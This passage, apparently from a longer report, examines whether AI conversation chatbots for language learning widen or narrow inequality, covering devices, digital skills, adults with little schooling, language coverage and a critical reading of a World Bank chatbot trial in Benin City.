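General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot offer free conversation, so price alone doesn't exclude anyone who has a device and a connection. But a practice app chooses the topic, the level and the kind of correction, while someone using a general chatbot has to ask for all of these. The teacher who practised German with ChatGPT found that it seldom corrected mistakes unless told to. Free chatbots therefore remove the fee but require more skill, which is also unevenly distributed.

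### Devices and connections

Most migrants have a mobile phone, and spoken practice can need little data. Speech compressed to about 30 kilobits a second, a common rate for internet calls, uses a little over 2 megabytes in ten minutes in each direction. An app that sends uncompressed sound can use more than ten times as much. For many learners the bigger difficulty is probably a connection that drops out, because a spoken conversation, unlike a downloaded exercise, needs a continuous signal.

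Some schools also lack the equipment and internet access that chatbots need. Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* that only 57% of Indian schools have working computers and 54% have internet access. They tested a spoken chatbot, ChatFriend, with 23 pupils at four low-fee private schools in Delhi, and had to bring the tablets themselves.

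Having a device is also not enough without suitable content. Shashidhara and colleagues cite a trial in Honduras in which laptops replaced printed textbooks in poor primary schools, with no significant difference in learning. They also cite research with 149 college students in rural Tamil Nadu, whose listening improved with mobile apps only when they had reliable access to a device and material designed for their circumstances.

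### Digital skills

Creating an account can stop a learner before the first conversation. In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, many pupils had trouble registering with Copilot during the first weeks (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). In Delhi, teachers entered each pupil's name and grade before the session, and the tablet opened on a ready-made topic, "Best Friend". The chatbot spoke first, and the pupil only had to hold down a button to answer.

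An adult at home has no teacher to do this. Many adult migrants use social media and messaging confidently on a phone but have less experience with laptops, online applications or official websites. However, when Müge Satar and colleagues ran workshops with a cultural web app in Finland, Spain, Türkiye and the UK, they found no inherent deficit in migrants' digital skills compared with those of local people. Participants rated their own skills, so the study can't rule out a difference in actual skill. Still, schooling and experience are probably better guides than migration status to who needs help.

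Teachers' attitudes matter too, because a course is one of the few places where an adult can get that help. Linda Febring and Signild Risenfors observed 28 lessons in a Swedish programme for newly arrived migrants and found that teachers restricted students' use of digital tools, partly out of distrust. Edwin Creely and colleagues studied adult English providers across Australia and found that many learners were keen to learn about generative AI, but teachers were hesitant to introduce it.

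Teachers have good reasons to be cautious about chatbots, including wrong corrections and risks to personal data. But if courses leave chatbots out, mostly the learners with the strongest digital skills will find one and set it up well by themselves. Spending twenty minutes of class time on writing instructions for a chatbot ("Use short sentences. Correct my past tense.") would help the other learners most.

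### Adults with little schooling

Some adults start learning a second language without being able to read well in any language. The field that teaches and studies them is called LESLLA, for Literacy Education and Second Language Learning for Adults. Few studies examine how these adults learn with technology, since most recruit university students. A 2024 literature review by Guichon found that the leading journals on language learning and technology had published many articles on the digital literacy of international students but few on that of migrants and refugees. Migrants' lack of time, distrust of authorities and insecure position may explain why the existing studies are small and lose many participants.

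Annelies Jehoul, Helena Van Nuffel and Mariet Schiepers studied courses in Belgium that combine classroom teaching with online learning of Dutch for such adults. They argue that online learning could, paradoxically, strengthen basic skills among the people it most easily excludes. They conclude that the combination needs careful design, effective teachers and support from the education centres. This is reasonable given their literature review and analysis of learners' and teachers' needs, but neither method measures how much anyone learned.

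Most spoken chatbots still require reading, even though speech seems an obvious solution for people who can't read. A learner has to choose a topic from a menu, accept the terms and allow the app to use the microphone. ChatFriend is less of a voice tool than its button suggests, because it also shows every turn as text, which helps pupils who can read.

A fully voice-based design could open with a single button, greet the learner in their first language and let them change topic by saying so. To practise a visit to a pharmacy, it could say "I need something for a cough", wait for the learner to repeat it, and then play the pharmacist. ChatFriend already has part of this, since a pupil who got stuck could ask a question in Hindi and get an English translation or explanation.

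Voice alone would leave several problems unsolved:

- The learner would still be unable to read a letter, a form or the written part of a language test. A voice-only chatbot could postpone literacy teaching but not replace it.
- Most learners write new words down and look at them later. Someone who can't write needs the app to replay yesterday's phrases or a picture to remember them by.
- A learner who can't read the transcript has little chance of noticing that the software misheard a word.
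- An explanation such as "use the past tense here" assumes grammar lessons that the learner may never have had. An example and a chance to repeat it would probably work better.

Learners also need a minimum level of the language, below which they can hardly hold a conversation. In the pilot for the Delhi study, Grade 8 pupils communicated with the chatbot better than Grade 7 pupils, so the researchers selected slightly more pupils from Grade 8. The main study reports notable gains in the pupils' confidence, but it lasted six days and had no control group, so it can't show whether their English improved. There is even less evidence for adults with little schooling, so teachers should treat a voice chatbot as an experiment and supervise its use.

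### Which languages the apps cover

Companies release conversation features first in the languages with the most paying learners. Speak launched AI Tutor Calls for English and Spanish and says other languages will follow. Duolingo is extending its courses to B2 in the nine most popular languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Portuguese.

That list suits a tourist or a student better than many migrants. It includes the local language for a refugee in Germany or France, but not for one in Sweden, Finland or the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. A general chatbot can converse in Swedish or Finnish, but grammar correction and speech recognition can be less reliable in smaller languages. Refugees learning these languages may therefore get more wrong feedback, and they have fewer specialised apps to choose from.

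Beginners also need menus, translations and explanations in a language they understand, so an app that teaches German through English helps only those who know English. A large language model can in principle explain German in Somali or Tigrinya at no extra cost to its developer, whereas somebody has to write a conventional course for each pair of languages. However, beginners cannot check whether the explanations are right, and often their teachers cannot either. Developers could ask bilingual speakers to check a few hundred explanations in each language before offering it.

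### An after-school programme in Benin City

Learners may benefit unequally even when they all have access. The World Bank trial in Benin City is useful because it provided the computers, internet connection and help that poor learners often lack.

De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically 15 years old, at nine public schools with computer rooms. About half expressed interest, and the researchers randomly assigned 657 of these to the programme and 671 to a control group, which continued with ordinary lessons. (The figure of 759 pupils in the survey of unassisted tests includes only those who took the final test.) The programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week.

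Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum. A teacher supplied the first prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers, and the pairs continued the conversation. The teachers had three days of training. They kept the pupils on task and warned them that the chatbot could be wrong, but did not teach the topic. At the end, the group discussed what they had learned. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but pupils could use the chatbot in most sessions.

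| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| English section of the final test | 0.24 |
| Digital skills section | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of AI section | 0.31 |
| Whole final test | 0.31 |
| School's own third-term exam | 0.21 |

The 95% confidence interval for the English effect is about 0.1 to 0.4. The effect on the school exam is encouraging because that exam covered the whole year's material, not just the six weeks. But the final test was multiple choice on paper, so the trial provides no evidence about speaking.

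De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that a Nigerian pupil normally gains only about 0.16 standard deviations a year, so the comparison reflects slow progress in the schools as much as the strength of the programme. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. The higher figure assumes that 72 sessions would teach six times as much as 12, which no one has observed.

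### What the comparison with no programme can show

The control pupils went home after school, while the others had up to 18 extra hours of English with a computer and a teacher in the room. The trial therefore estimates the effect of all of this together, not of the chatbot alone.

De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains the result, since tutoring in large groups usually has small effects and the sessions averaged 30 pupils. This is a fair argument that teacher attention was not the only cause, but the pupils also spent the time practising English with a partner. A second group that did scripted exercises with the same teachers, computers and hours would have isolated what the chatbot added. De Simone and colleagues instead suggest a comparison with one-to-one human tutoring, which would not isolate the chatbot's contribution.

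A school with no after-school programme would be paying for the whole package, which cost about $48 a pupil in the pilot, excluding electricity and buildings. The researchers estimate that a full year would cost $124 a pupil. A year of Speak's Premium Plus costs $165 and does not include a teacher.

A more serious problem is that only 64% of the chatbot group and 50% of the control group took the final test. The main analysis covers 654 pupils, about half of those assigned.

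The researchers tried two corrections. Giving more weight to pupils who resembled the missing ones reduced the English effect to 0.19. The other method assumes the worst and the best about who was missing, and they report a range of 0.20 to 0.24. That range looks too narrow. Given the published losses, the method would remove about 22% of the chatbot pupils who took the test. Removing the highest-scoring 22% from a bell curve lowers the average by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, enough to eliminate the effect. This worst case is unlikely, but the reported range should include it unless the researchers used a different count of missing pupils.

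San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. Their check makes data-processing errors less likely, but it can't supply data on the missing pupils.

### Who gained most

The next table gives estimated effects for different pupils, calculated from the published regressions. The effects are on scores for the whole final test, which included questions on AI and digital skills as well as English.

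| Pupils | Effect on the whole test |
|---|---|
| Girls | 0.38 |
| Boys | −0.04 |
| Earlier school exam one standard deviation above average | 0.46 |
| Earlier school exam one standard deviation below average | 0.16 |
| Household means one standard deviation above average | about 0.46 |
| Household means one standard deviation below average | about 0.15 |

The difference between girls and boys is the least reliable. Nearly four in five pupils were girls, so the estimate for boys comes from a small group and is compatible with a moderate gain. De Simone and colleagues also warn that one girls-only school, which had been doing worse than the others, affects the result.

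The overall effect also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, the largest, it falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise, not systematically lower. Students at the other eight schools may have gained less.

Stronger and better-off pupils gained about three times as much as weaker and poorer ones. Poorer pupils were often using a computer for almost the first time, which could explain part of the difference. Attendance seems to explain little of it. Pupils in the programme attended 72% of sessions on average, and those with better exam scores or from better-off households attended only a fraction of a day more. Monitors' reports suggest that pupils learned little in the first sessions while they got used to the technology. If so, the gap might shrink in a longer programme, or with computer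 lessons beforehand. The gap may also be smaller for English alone, since pupils who already had a computer at home would find the digital questions easier.

### Do chatbots narrow gaps or widen them?

Weng and Fu (2025) argue in *Generative AI in Language Education* that generative AI can narrow inequalities. They reviewed 32 studies and conclude that it can adapt to individual needs, raise motivation and confidence, and support economically disadvantaged learners. These benefits are plausible, but the review could hardly have reached the opposite conclusion because it included only studies with a clear focus on using AI to bridge divides or promote equity. Only three of the studies were purely quantitative, and the most common sources of data were questionnaires and interviews. Eighteen took place only in higher education and nine only in schools, and the review has no category for adult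 education.

To show that a gap has narrowed, a study has to measure it before and after. A poor student's report that ChatGPT helped is evidence of a benefit, but a richer student might have gained more. The few studies that compare gains have mixed results. The Korean trial found that weaker learners gained more from an unlimited chatbot, though that result was fragile, and the meta-analyses tentatively suggest that beginners gain more. The Nigerian trial found larger gains for stronger learners.

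These findings may be compatible. The weaker Korean learners were university students who had phones and had studied English for years, so they could use the app as easily as the stronger ones. In Benin City, weaker pupils had to read a chatbot's explanations in English, and some were learning to use a computer at the same time. A chatbot seems most likely to narrow a gap in language skills between learners who differ in little else.

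The evidence on access is clearer. Paid conversation features reach a small minority of app users, the best-supported languages are the most popular ones, and most designs favour people who read easily. Falling costs should reduce the price barrier faster than the language and literacy barriers. Richer learners may gain less if a chatbot only replaces a tutor they could already afford, but no trial reviewed here tests that.

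De Simone and colleagues note that a programme may leave nobody worse off and still increase inequality. Whether the wider gap matters depends on what learners need the language for. If they compete for a limited number of university places or jobs, a poorer pupil who gains 0.15 while a classmate gains 0.46 falls behind. A migrant who needs B1 for a settlement permit only has to reach a fixed standard, and someone explaining a symptom to a doctor only has to be understood, so neither loses anything when other learners improve faster.

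For integration courses, how much the learners who struggle most improve therefore matters more than the gap between them and other learners. A course provider that introduces a chatbot should record how long each learner uses it and compare results by years of schooling. If learners with little schooling hardly use it, the provider can spend money on supervised sessions and simpler devices instead of subscriptions. If they use it as much as others but learn little, more access won't help, and they need time with a teacher.
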